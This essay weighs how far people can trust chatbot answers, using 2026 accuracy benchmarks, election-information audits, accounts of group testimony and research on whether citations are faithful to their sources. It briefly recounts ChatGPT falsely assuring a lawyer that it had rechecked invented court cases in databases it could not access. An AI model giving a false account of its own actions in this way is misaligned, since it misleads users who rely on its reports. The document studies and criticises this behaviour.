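Magnus considers five checks, which he first described in *On Trusting Wikipedia* (Magnus, 2009):

- **Authority.** Someone who reads in *The New York Times* that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn has died can believe it because the paper is usually right about such things.
- **Plausibility of style.** A person who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics.
- **Plausibility of content.** A reader can reject the claim that Idaho potato farmers arranged Princess Diana's death, wherever it appears.
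- **Calibration.** A reader tests a source on matters she knows about, and if it gets those right, she believes it on others.
- **Sampling.** A reader consults several sources and believes what more than one of them reports.

Magnus argues that all five checks fail with chatbots, though he allows that there may be others and that people can combine checks. His main examples come from 2023, when ChatGPT could not look up a court case. Chatbots can now search, calculate and run programs that verify their results, so each check needs retesting.

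### Authority

According to Magnus, a chatbot can't be an authority because it can't be concerned with the truth. He thinks it has only a model of discourse, of how people put words together, and no independent model of the world. He suggests that a language model trained on chess games and conversations about chess might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move or tell a story about Bobby Fischer.

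Magnus considers a counterexample from Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a model only on records of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He replies that a chatbot's training text also includes debates about the game's history and analysis of Shakespeare's *Othello*. Any model of the board would therefore be part of a larger model of discourse, and unrelated associations could disturb it.

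His most vivid example is two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. ChatGPT had even assured one of them that the opinions were genuine and that it had looked them up again in legal databases, which it could not access.

Current chatbots can often consult the database. They can also do a sum with a calculator or submit a proof to a proof checker, and the result doesn't depend on how people usually write about the subject. Even if Magnus is right about the language model alone, his premise is false for a system that includes these tools. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. A model that was only good at sounding like a mathematician would not get that score.

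When a chatbot uses a tool, much of its answer's authority comes from the tool or the page it consulted, and that source can be unreliable. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots made more than 3,000 guides for addresses across the United States. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist. The chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites with false information, and those websites also appeared to be partly AI-generated. A voter therefore has to ask who published the page, as she would if she had found it herself.

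### Style and content

Style is normally some evidence of expertise, because people tend to learn the language of a field along with its content. Magnus argues that language models break this link, since training gives them an expert's style whether or not the content is right. Style has not become a reliable sign of expertise again since 2023. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports on a Forum AI study of four leading chatbots, in which nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) adds that many biased or inaccurate answers were more misleading because they were stated confidently.

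Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, suggest why users may miss such errors. A chatbot writes fluently, calls itself "I" and answers follow-up questions, so users may treat it as something like another person and trust it more than they should. In March 2023 one of them asked ChatGPT when the *Mona Lisa* was painted, and it answered 1802, about three centuries too late. Someone who needed to ask might not notice the mistake, though anyone who knows a little art history would. Heersmink and colleagues don't measure how often people notice wrong answers. That rate matters because, in Iizuka's model of filtering, a user who misjudges answers more often than not would do better to believe everything.

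Magnus accepts that a reader can reject an answer because its content is implausible. He asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label found in only a handful of philosophy papers, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The name alone shows that this is wrong. Checking for plausibility still catches some mistakes. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports two responses in which the chatbot Muse Spark gave the date of the US election as 4 November 2026. That date is a Wednesday, and American voters know that federal elections fall on a Tuesday. But a registration deadline that is wrong by a week looks as plausible as the right one.

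Magnus doesn't think plausibility can count in a chatbot's favour. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, that may be reason enough to believe it if little is at stake. But he argues that a chatbot can't distinguish between asserting and guessing, so it gives no warning when it is only speculating.

### How often models guess

One way to test this claim is to count how often a model answers when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) asks models factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The firm takes the questions a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Scores range from zero, for a model that always admits ignorance, to 100 percent, for one that guesses whenever it doesn't know.

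In autumn 2026, the rates for leading models ranged from 4 to 59 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, as did Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. Artificial Analysis measured 11 percent for Carbon at high effort in October, and 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also at maximum effort, had the highest rate, which Artificial Analysis reported in November in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

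So Magnus's claim is now false of some models. Gemini 4 Argon usually abstains when it lacks the answer, which makes the answers it gives more credible. The claim remains a fair warning about models that guess half the time.

The guessing rate is easy to mistake for the share of answers that are wrong. If a model knows the answer to a share *a* of the questions and guesses wrongly on a share *g* of the rest, then, leaving partial answers aside, the share of its answers that are true is

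*a* / (*a* + *g*(1 − *a*)).

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 percent of the questions correctly, the most of any model. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 67, so it was wrong on about 12 percent. Its guessing rate, the share of the questions it didn't get right on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining, was therefore roughly 57 percent. Still, about 87 percent of the answers it gave were right. An imaginary model that answered only 40 percent of the questions correctly but had a guessing rate of 4 percent would be right about 94 percent of the time when it answered. It would be less useful, because it would decline more than half the questions, but a user would have more reason to believe its answers.

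### Calibration

Readers can calibrate their trust in an ordinary source by testing it on a topic they know, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ran out exactly where theirs did. Magnus thinks that with a chatbot this can happen without any coincidence. ChatGPT could give a good account of the argument from inductive risk, a well-known topic closely related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, and then get the thesis itself completely wrong. A philosopher who knew about inductive risk and tested the chatbot on it would have trusted its answer about the thesis.

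A user's own tests are also usually too short to show that a chatbot is highly reliable. A chatbot that is right three times in four has a 6 percent chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06), and one that is right nine times in ten has a 35 percent chance. Ten correct answers are therefore weak evidence that the chatbot is right more than nine times in ten.

An organisation can do the same thing on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private so that developers can't train models on them. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions were almost perfectly correlated and differed by an average of 0.2 points. This suggests that a model's score on the public questions is a good guide to how it will do on unseen questions of the same kind. The score is a much weaker guide to how it will do on a different kind of question,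 such as when to register to vote.

The most detailed recent evidence on that subject comes from a test that the consultancy Dewey Digital ran for a nonprofit before the US midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report interim results from 151,872 answers by seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features. The researchers asked about 63 closely contested races, using the exact wording of questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. The answers contained more than 1.5 million citations, about ten each, so this was mainly a test of retrieved answers.

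In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The researchers judged that 5.9 percent could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline or going on the wrong day. The choice of chatbot mattered more than the question. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) describes one case in which Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Services failed to answer 32 percent of the voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English.

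Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, according to NPR (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the ordinary website.

Other tests produced different figures, partly because they measured different things. ISD classed 29 percent of responses to general questions in English as incomplete, inaccurate or outdated, but more than half of these were merely incomplete or unclear. ISD judged that 12 percent could seriously mislead someone, about twice the rate in the Dewey Digital test.

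Magnus wrote that a single error rate for chatbots makes no sense, because the rate depends on the chatbot, the version, the topic and the wording. The 2026 figures support him on this, but they also show that someone can measure the rate for a particular chatbot on a particular kind of question, which is what a user needs to know. Such figures go out of date quickly. The best accuracy Artificial Analysis had recorded was 57 percent in April 2026 and 79 percent that autumn, even though the April figure came from an older and easier set of questions.

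### Sampling

Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Agreement between chatbots is indeed weak evidence, since they share many of their errors, but disagreement is more useful. If Claude and ChatGPT give a voter different registration deadlines, at least one is wrong, and she has learned with almost no effort that she needs to check.

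He also asks why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources should bother with the chatbot. One answer is that finding something can be much harder than checking it. A voter who doesn't know which office sets the deadline can have a chatbot find the official page and then read the date for herself. A mathematician can check a chatbot's proof that she could not have discovered. In both cases the chatbot is useful even though the user doesn't take its word.

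Style still fails as one of the five checks. Content works mainly for rejecting answers, except with models that seldom guess. The other three checks can work if the user applies them to the right thing, such as the page behind an answer or a large test on similar questions. Magnus ends with a rule, adapted from the sociologist Harry Collins, that people should not trust a chatbot without a reason they can explain clearly. A chatbot's measured record on the kind of question being asked is such a reason.

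### An expert but not an ordinary testifier

In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, a master's thesis at Colorado State University, DuVall (2026) argues that a model can be a credible expert on a subject but not a credible ordinary testifier, the kind of person one might ask about a road closure.

For the first half of the argument, DuVall uses Thomas Grundmann's definition of an expert as someone who has more evidence about a subject than most people, reasons from it better than they do, and is competent as a result. A model could meet this definition in organic chemistry, say, without meeting it in algebra. But a layperson must also be able to recognise an expert. DuVall collects eleven signs of expertise from the literature and concludes that an ideal model could show eight:

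- its views agree with those of most experts in the field
- other experts approve of its answers
- it has a good track record
- it can teach the subject
- it keeps to what it is competent to judge, or adds a warning
- it knows what it doesn't know
- it is consistent
- it can tell similar cases apart.

The ideal model still falls short on freedom from bias and on selection by the scientific community. We cannot judge a model by how skillfully it answers objections, because it can always produce a reply.

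The track record is the most informative sign on this list. A model's agreement with other experts is weaker evidence than a person's would be, because the model may have learned the consensus from the experts' own writing. DuVall also says that models know what they don't know, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.2 can report when its training data ends. The guessing rates show that this is too generous to some models, since a model can report its cut-off date and still make up answers to half the questions it can't answer correctly.

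The second half of the argument applies three theories of ordinary testimony. One is Elizabeth Fricker's reductionism, under which a hearer should work out why the speaker made a statement and believe it only if the best explanation is that the speaker is sincere and competent. DuVall says that a chatbot has no tone of voice or body language to judge, has no evident reason to lie or to be honest, and always replies. But a letter has no tone of voice either, and some models now often decline to answer. A good track record can also give hearers the positive reasons that reductionists require.

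Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what she is told by default, as long as she watches for signs of trouble. DuVall suggests that the way a model produces answers, by choosing probable tokens, may always be such a sign. If it were, it would count equally against trusting the model as an expert. It seems better to treat the model's way of producing answers as a reason for doubt that a good track record can outweigh.

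The third theory, Jennifer Lackey's, also requires a suitable environment. In her example, Marvin asks Alfred what city he is in, and Alfred truthfully answers Smithville, but everyone else there would have lied. Marvin's belief is true only because he happened to ask the one honest person. DuVall thinks chatbot users are in the same position and cites several studies in which models were unreliable on a wide range of topics.

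This comparison shows a flaw in the argument. DuVall judges models as experts by what an ideal model could do, but as ordinary testifiers by what real models have done. Much of the conflict disappears if both questions concern the same model. Still, Smithville is a fair picture of a voter who opens whichever chatbot is on her phone. If it happens to be ChatGPT, she will probably get the right deadline, but she could as easily have asked one that is wrong a third of the time. If she had chosen her chatbot for its record, her true belief would not depend on luck in this way.

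DuVall's introduction states the conclusion less strongly than the abstract, allowing that a user can trust a model as an ordinary testifier after a lot of work. But the contrast between expert and everyday questions is real. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of a set of extremely hard mathematical problems, while ChatGPT gets one voting question in ten wrong. It would be odd for a human mathematician to be so much better at research than at looking up a date, but it makes sense for a model. Training and tools can correct it on mathematics, where programs can check an answer, but registration deadlines vary from state to state, change between elections and appear on outdated pages.

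### Three answers under four accounts

We can test the accounts of group testimony on three answers. In the first, a chatbot states from memory that moderate drinking probably doesn't protect the heart. In the second, it searches and gives a voter the registration deadline published by her state's election office. For the third, suppose Claude had told a mathematician its result about invariant subspaces as soon as a proof checker accepted it, before anyone at Anthropic had read the proof.

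The relevant group is the one with the best claim to be behind the answer. That is the training authors for the answer about wine and the election office for the answer about the deadline. No group has a good claim to be behind the answer about the theorem. Choosing the company instead would change little, since it has no view about wine, doesn't set the deadline and has not yet adopted the theorem.

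| Account | Recalled: wine probably doesn't protect the heart | Retrieved: the registration deadline | Derived: the new theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summative account | Only if the authors who know the subject believed it and training preserved their view | Yes, if the answer repeats the date correctly, because the office's staff know it | No, because nobody believed it yet |
| Non-summative account (Tollefsen) | No, because the authors never formed a common view | Yes, on the same condition, if the voter has reason to think the office credible | No, because no group had adopted it |
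| Statement view (Lackey) | Yes, if the model is reliable on such questions, which is hard to establish | Yes, for a chatbot that seldom gets deadlines wrong | Yes, because the proof checker makes the statement reliable |
| Trust view (Miranda Fricker) | No, because nobody has made a commitment to the user | Yes, if the voter reads the office's page; otherwise she has its commitment only second-hand | No, because nobody has vouched for it yet |

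A "no" in the table means that, on that account, no testimony warrants the belief. The user may still have other evidence. Miranda Fricker, who allows that eavesdroppers can have warrant, could accept that the proof checker gives the mathematician warrant to believe the theorem.

On all four accounts, believing the chatbot about the deadline can be warranted, as long as it reports the deadline correctly. The accounts differ most on the theorem. It would be very strange to tell the mathematician that she has no good reason to believe a result that a proof checker has accepted, so defenders of the other three accounts have to say that her reason does not come from group testimony. That is plausible, but they then concede that reliability can warrant a belief without group testimony.

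The deadline example is a better test because the group stays the same while the reliability changes. Suppose two voters ask different chatbots for the deadline, and both chatbots search for the same office's page. The first voter's chatbot gets one in ten answers about voting wrong, and the second voter's gets one in three wrong. The first voter has much better reason to believe her answer, though the same officials stand behind both. The error rates explain this difference, which group testimony can't.

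Group testimony does help explain where an answer's reliability comes from. A chatbot that copies dates from official pages is reliable partly because the officials know the dates and publish them carefully. Treating its answer as group testimony also helps a user see what would undermine it, such as news that the office has changed the deadline. The summative account similarly directs attention to what cardiologists think, which is the right place to check whether a recalled answer about wine is likely to be true.

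The statement view also has a problem, because every answer belongs to several classes with different error rates. A voter who asks Claude in Spanish about a deadline in Nevada could consult the rate for all seven services, for Claude, or for voting answers in Spanish. The error rate for the narrowest class with enough data is usually the best guide, but nobody may have measured it. The problem is worse for questions about wine and the heart, since experts disagree and a tester therefore has no agreed answers to mark against. The closest available figure is a model's accuracy on settled medical questions, which may overstate its accuracy on disputed ones. Someone who remembers only a chatbot's answer about wine has reason to treat it as a summary of what people have written, and should look for a recent review of the evidence before changing how much she drinks.

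### Reliability without accountability

DuVall thinks reliability isn't enough for trust, and gives the example of two laboratories that make equally accurate predictions. One does careful science, while the other makes all its decisions with a magic 8-ball, a toy that gives random answers. Most people would trust only the first. But they know the toy's answers are random, so they attribute the second laboratory's success to luck and don't expect it to last. If it kept succeeding over thousands of new predictions, they would have to conclude that the toy's answers weren't random. How a source reaches its answers matters here because it is evidence of whether the source will be right next time.

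A stronger version of the objection concerns accountability. A chatbot may be right 95 percent of the time, but if it misleads a voter, it can't apologise or make amends, and its maker has told her to check its answers. On Miranda Fricker's view, nobody has accepted responsibility for what she came to believe by relying on it. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, also ask for more than competence in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*. They think trustworthy AI agents must be open to being proved wrong and show intellectual virtues in their behaviour. But they side with reliabilism on the narrower question of justification, saying in a footnote that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth if it can reliably track it.

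Reliability gives people reason to believe an answer, while accountability gives them recourse if it is wrong. If two chatbots each get one deadline in ten wrong, a voter has equally good reason to believe the date either gives her, even if only one of the companies behind them compensates people it misleads. If a wrong date makes her miss the deadline, she can claim compensation only from that company, and the money won't restore her vote.

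Accountability also gives her a reason to expect the chatbot to stay reliable. A company that has to answer for mistakes has an incentive to find and correct them. McQue reports that after the voting test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Magnus warns that such a change may be a general improvement or may only stop the answer that caused embarrassment, and a user can't tell which unless someone repeats the test with new questions.

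Magnus mentions the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude, a settled disposition not to deliberate. A chatbot's good record can make it reasonable to believe an answer without justifying that attitude, because the company may replace the version that earned the record next week. The objection is therefore right about trust in this demanding sense, but it doesn't show that a belief based on a good record is unwarranted. A voter whose chatbot has done well on recent tests can reasonably believe the registration deadline it gives her, and still check the election office's page before waiting until the last day to register.

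## Showing where an answer comes from

A voter can check a registration deadline against its source only if the chatbot shows her the source. The accounts of group testimony differ on what else she needs to see.

On the summative account, a user needs to know whose views went into the answer. For a recalled answer about wine, she needs to know which web pages shaped it and whether cardiologists or wine merchants wrote them. On Tollefsen's non-summative account, she needs to know which body issued the statement and how it reached its position. A chatbot that cites a national guideline on alcohol should name the committee, and the user should be able to find out whether its members reviewed the trials or only negotiated a wording. On the statement view, she needs the chatbot's track record on questions like hers, from a test of the version she is using, and can do without the information the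 first two accounts require. On Miranda Fricker's trust view, she needs to know who has vouched for the answer and where to complain.

Users also need to know whether the chatbot looked the answer up. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) reports that when Wired asked several AI platforms about the US capture of Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, some gave wildly inaccurate answers, even though such platforms can search for news. A label saying that the chatbot answered without searching would help here, because a model's training data doesn't cover events that happened after its training. For a derived answer, such as a weekly total of alcohol, it is most useful to show the working, which a reader can check without any source.

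### Supporting a claim and causing it

A page can support a claim without having had any part in producing it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those the system retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. Suppose a chatbot, relying only on its training, writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then cites a retrieved page that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalisation, because the citation is correct but the page did not affect the answer.

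Someone who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital can open the linked page and check, so it is enough for her that the page supports the answer. Whether the page was the cause of the answer matters more to someone who plans to rely on the chatbot again. Suppose the chatbot gives a voter last year's registration deadline from its training data and links to the election office's page. The deadline is the same this year, so the page confirms it. If the office changes the date next year, the chatbot may give her the old date with the same link. Cause also matters for deciding which writers deserve credit or payment and, on the summative account, whose testimony the answer could be.

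Whether a cited source supports an answer is a separate question from whether it caused the answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026), which concerns legal answers, points out that a model may invent a citation even though its verdict follows the real authority. It may also cite a real authority and describe it accurately even though its verdict doesn't depend on that authority.

### Citing the documents that a search found

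In the most common method, the system searches for passages relevant to the user's question, numbers them and adds them to the model's input. The model then writes an answer and marks each sentence with the number of a passage. If the software turns these numbers into links, the reader can be fairly sure that the linked page exists and that the model had its text available. She can read the page to check whether it supports the sentence, but the link doesn't show whether the model used it. The links also may not include every page the system retrieved. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) cites research that found a difference between the pages a chatbot apparently visited and those it cited.

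Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to give cited answers. They had it answer questions from five Wikipedia passages, took a short phrase from each answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they asked again. The bare phrase was no reason to cite the passage, but the model often cited it. Among answers that repeated the original phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12 percent of the time when it was a random passage, 57 percent when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55 percent when the model had previously cited it for something else.

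The last figure is hard to interpret, because a model may cite a passage again for its original reason. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, therefore repeated the test with a control, and counted only the difference that the added words made:

attributable rate = *P*(cites the passage | words added) − *P*(cites the passage | words not added).

When they added words to passages that a model had already cited for something else, the model cited those passages somewhere in its new answer 79 to 90 percent of the time. In the control, without the added words, it cited them every time. The added words had, if anything, reduced citations, but a researcher who reported only the first figure would have concluded that post-rationalisation was rampant.

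Their main test gave a small Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, relevant passages that it had not cited before, for which the control rate is zero. When the researchers added four words to such a passage, the model wrongly cited it in 14.0, 14.8 and 9.1 percent of cases on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and in 2.9 percent on a set based on other web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, it gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article was still available.

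These rates come from a test designed to mislead the model, so they don't mean that one in seven ordinary citations leads to the wrong page. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that, because the doctored passage contains the claim's words, a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Still, the test is good evidence that this model's citations depend on wording, and that a reader can't infer from them which passage the answer came from.

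Training a model to find correct answers didn't solve the problem. Khan and Bhuyan compared the Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding right answers. The test detected no improvement in how faithfully any of the agents cited, though it could have missed changes smaller than about 7 percentage points. One did slightly worse on the web questions. Training probably didn't help because an agent earned the same reward for a right answer whichever passage it cited. Khan and Bhuyan propose penalizing models during training for following planted words. Their test gave every model the same five passages, so it doesn't show how the agents cite when they choose their own searches.

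A more direct test for cause is to remove a document and run the model again. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) lists this among methods that recover sources from the model's own computation, along with methods that examine its internal signals. If the deadline disappears from the answer when the election office's page is removed, that page was probably the cause. If the deadline stays, the test is less informative, because the model may have used the office's page the first time and taken the deadline from another page or from its training the second time.

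### Finding support after the answer is written

A system can also write the answer and then look for sources. It splits the answer into claims, searches for pages about each one, has a second model judge whether a page supports the claim, and attaches the best match. Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design, since a page found later can't have shaped the answer.

Sources found after an answer is generated can still be useful. If a chatbot's training leads it to answer that moderate drinking probably doesn't protect the heart, and a search then finds a recent review that agrees, the review is better evidence than whatever forum posts and articles the model learned from. But the interface is misleading if it presents the review as the answer's origin. A label such as "supporting source found afterwards" would avoid this. The system may also search only for pages that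 agree with its answer, and so find support for a mistake.

Finding the document that contains the information in an answer is much harder than finding one on the same topic. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) built a test that includes decoys, which are documents on the same subject with the crucial facts removed. The best standard search method placed the right document among its first ten results 37 percent of the time, averaged over nine models and several styles of question. A program they trained for the task raised this to 52 percent, so an auditor who read all ten results would still miss the right document almost half the time.

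### Matching the answer's words to the training text

For recalled answers, the most direct evidence of a link to the training text is a run of identical words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that finds such runs for the open Olmo models. The training data of the largest model it covers contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the post-training data. The tool works in five steps:

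1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, without crossing a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps the most distinctive stretches. To do so, it multiplies together how common each token is and prefers the lowest products, which favours long stretches with rare words.
3. For each of these, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges extracts from the same document.
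5. It ranks the documents by how closely their words match the whole question and answer, and highlights the most relevant.

To speed up the first step, Liu and colleagues sort every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. The program can then look up a phrase almost as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, rather than reading through the whole corpus, which would take far too long. It processes an average answer of 458 tokens in about four and a half seconds.

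In one example from Liu and colleagues, the model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool found the phrase in the training data, and the user could open the document and often find the address of the original page. The match proves that the words were in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, and that users shouldn't treat the documents as supporting evidence or citations. A common phrase may come from thousands of other pages, and a document may contain words that its writer doesn't endorse.

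The tool also misses sources whose wording has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. It did well on very short extracts, but in longer ones each new name broke up the matching text, and the tool no longer ranked the true source first. A paraphrase of a cardiologist's article would presumably cause the same difficulty. Outsiders can't run such a tool on most commercial models, because the companies don't release the training data.

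### Estimating which training text influenced an answer

Influence functions, which Ruis and colleagues used to compare recalled and derived answers, address cause directly. They estimate from the finished model how much retraining it without a document would change the probability of an answer. With *z* for the training document and *y* for the answer, the standard formula is

*I*(*z*, *y*) = ∇*L*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*).

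Here *L* is the model's prediction error, and ∇*L*(*z*) shows how a small change in each weight would alter its error on the document. ∇*L*(*y*) does the same for the answer. If the two point in similar directions, training on the document also makes the answer more probable. The matrix *H* describes how the error curves as the weights change, and corrects for some weights mattering much more than others.

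Ranking a full set of pretraining documents for one question takes about as much computation as pretraining the model, so Ruis and colleagues used a sample. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, avoided repeating the work for each question by compressing and storing the result for each document. They could then search all 365 million passages used to pretrain an 8-billion-parameter model, using an index of 87 terabytes.

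To measure the difference between support and cause, they trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and recorded how much the probability of a correct answer rose. Wikipedia sentences that stated the fact raised it by 0.52 percent on average. Sentences picked by their influence method, many of which didn't state the fact, raised it by 0.90 percent. In the model's own training data, keyword search returned a supporting passage in its first ten results for 85 percent of the facts, compared with 52 percent for the influence method. But the influence method's passages raised the probability of a correct answer more than twice as much as those from keyword search.

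Some of the influential passages are easy to understand. When the model completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed from the name. Other passages seem to be noise, such as a podcast announcement that ranked first for the city where Cadillac was founded. The extra training step is also a limited test of cause, because if the model learned a fact thoroughly early on, one more sentence stating it may change little, even if such sentences taught it the fact. But Chang and colleagues found that influence and support coincided more as models grew and trained for longer.

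Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked influence functions by retraining. They trained small models on Wikipedia with and without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was rare. Removing all these sentences lowered accuracy on the facts that Wikipedia covered well by only 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5 percent. For each fact that a model had learned only with these sentences, they then examined the ten sentences that influence functions scored as most influential. Just 19 percent mentioned both parts, while 66 percent mentioned only one.

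These models are far smaller than commercial ones. The most influential sentences for grammar were usually relevant, but for facts the results call for caution, because an influence score may be wrong, and even a correct one may identify a sentence that no reader would accept as a source. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that relying on such scores could lead to unfair payments to writers or unwarranted blame. Influence functions are therefore more useful to a researcher studying how a model learns than to a user who wants to check an answer about wine.

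### Teaching a model to name its sources

Pretraining preserves what people wrote better than who wrote it, so a model that cites from memory often invents the reference. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models which documents their facts came from. The simplest method is to add each document's title to the end of its text and continue training. Their stronger method also generates practice questions. Some give a title and ask what the document states, while others give facts from several documents and require an answer that cites the right titles. When the model answers a real question, the software allows it to cite only titles that exist.

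On questions about scientific papers, the stronger method raised the share of correct citations from 2.4 to 32.6 percent for a model with 7 billion parameters, so about two in three were still wrong. A model can also answer correctly without citing the right source. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without this training, scored 93 percent for the accuracy of its answers to these questions and zero for its citations, though the software did not restrict it to real titles. Its citations were more accurate on questions from Wikipedia, where an article's title is often the name of its subject.

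Huang and colleagues used invented documents to test whether the trained models were also guessing from titles. They ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and answer, and the right title came 208th on average. Even where the right title ranked lowest, about 40 percent of citations were correct, so the models had learned real connections between facts and documents. Such a citation is therefore evidence that the document contains the claim. It is weaker evidence that the document caused the answer, since the model learned to name a document for a fact that it may have picked up elsewhere.

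Marchal and colleagues want AI systems to go further and provide an audit trail on request, showing how the system reached its conclusion, which tools it used, how it vetted its evidence, and what would invalidate the conclusion. They note that models currently tend to produce plausible explanations for answers already reached. The software around the model can supply part of the trail more reliably. For example, a search log records which queries the system sent and which pages came back, regardless of what the model later writes about them.

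### What audits of citations have found

Auditors mostly test for support, because they can do so without access to the model. The best-known medical audit is SourceCheckup, from a team at Stanford. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an earlier version that generated questions like those people ask on medical forums, collected chatbots' answers and sources, and split each answer into statements. A language model then checked every statement against the sources. That model agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

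In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the program to assess seven models, with 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of statements were unsupported, and nearly half the answers were not fully supported.

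The figures for whole answers sound worse than they are, because an answer fails if even one of its statements is unsupported. An unsupported statement may also be true. But a patient who assumes that the links support everything in the answer would often be mistaken.

CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports a different test, by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. Researchers gave eight AI search tools extracts from 200 articles, ten from each of twenty publishers, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An answer counted as completely correct only if all four were right, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Search Fails at Citation* (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the tools answered more than 60 percent of the 1,600 queries incorrectly and rarely indicated uncertainty. This is good evidence that the tools of early 2025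 were bad at identifying where a text came from, but weaker evidence about ordinary questions, for which a chatbot can choose any page that contains the answer.

A study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, published in October 2025, came closer to ordinary use. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the news and judged about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45 percent. Sourcing problems were the most common. In 31 percent of answers, attributions were missing, misleading or otherwise seriously flawed, while 20 percent had major problems of accuracy. Broadcasters have an interest in how chatbots use their work, and judging whether a problem is "significant" is partly a matter of opinion. Even so, the result suggests that a chatbot can get the news right and still misreport who said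 it.

More recent results depend on the test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of systems that carry out long searches and write reports. In one, the share of cited pages that supported the claim ranged from 78 percent for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search. In the other, which used requests from real users of Perplexity, the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. The tasks and the marking differed, so comparing the two tests doesn't show whether citations are improving. Nobody has repeated the Tow Center's test in a way that would settle this for current models.

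*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, separates three questions that such audits tend to treat as one: whether a source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it is good enough for what the user intends to do. A link to a real trial of red wine might pass the first two tests and fail the third if the trial enrolled only healthy young men and the reader is a 70-year-old woman with high blood pressure.

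### What the law makes developers publish

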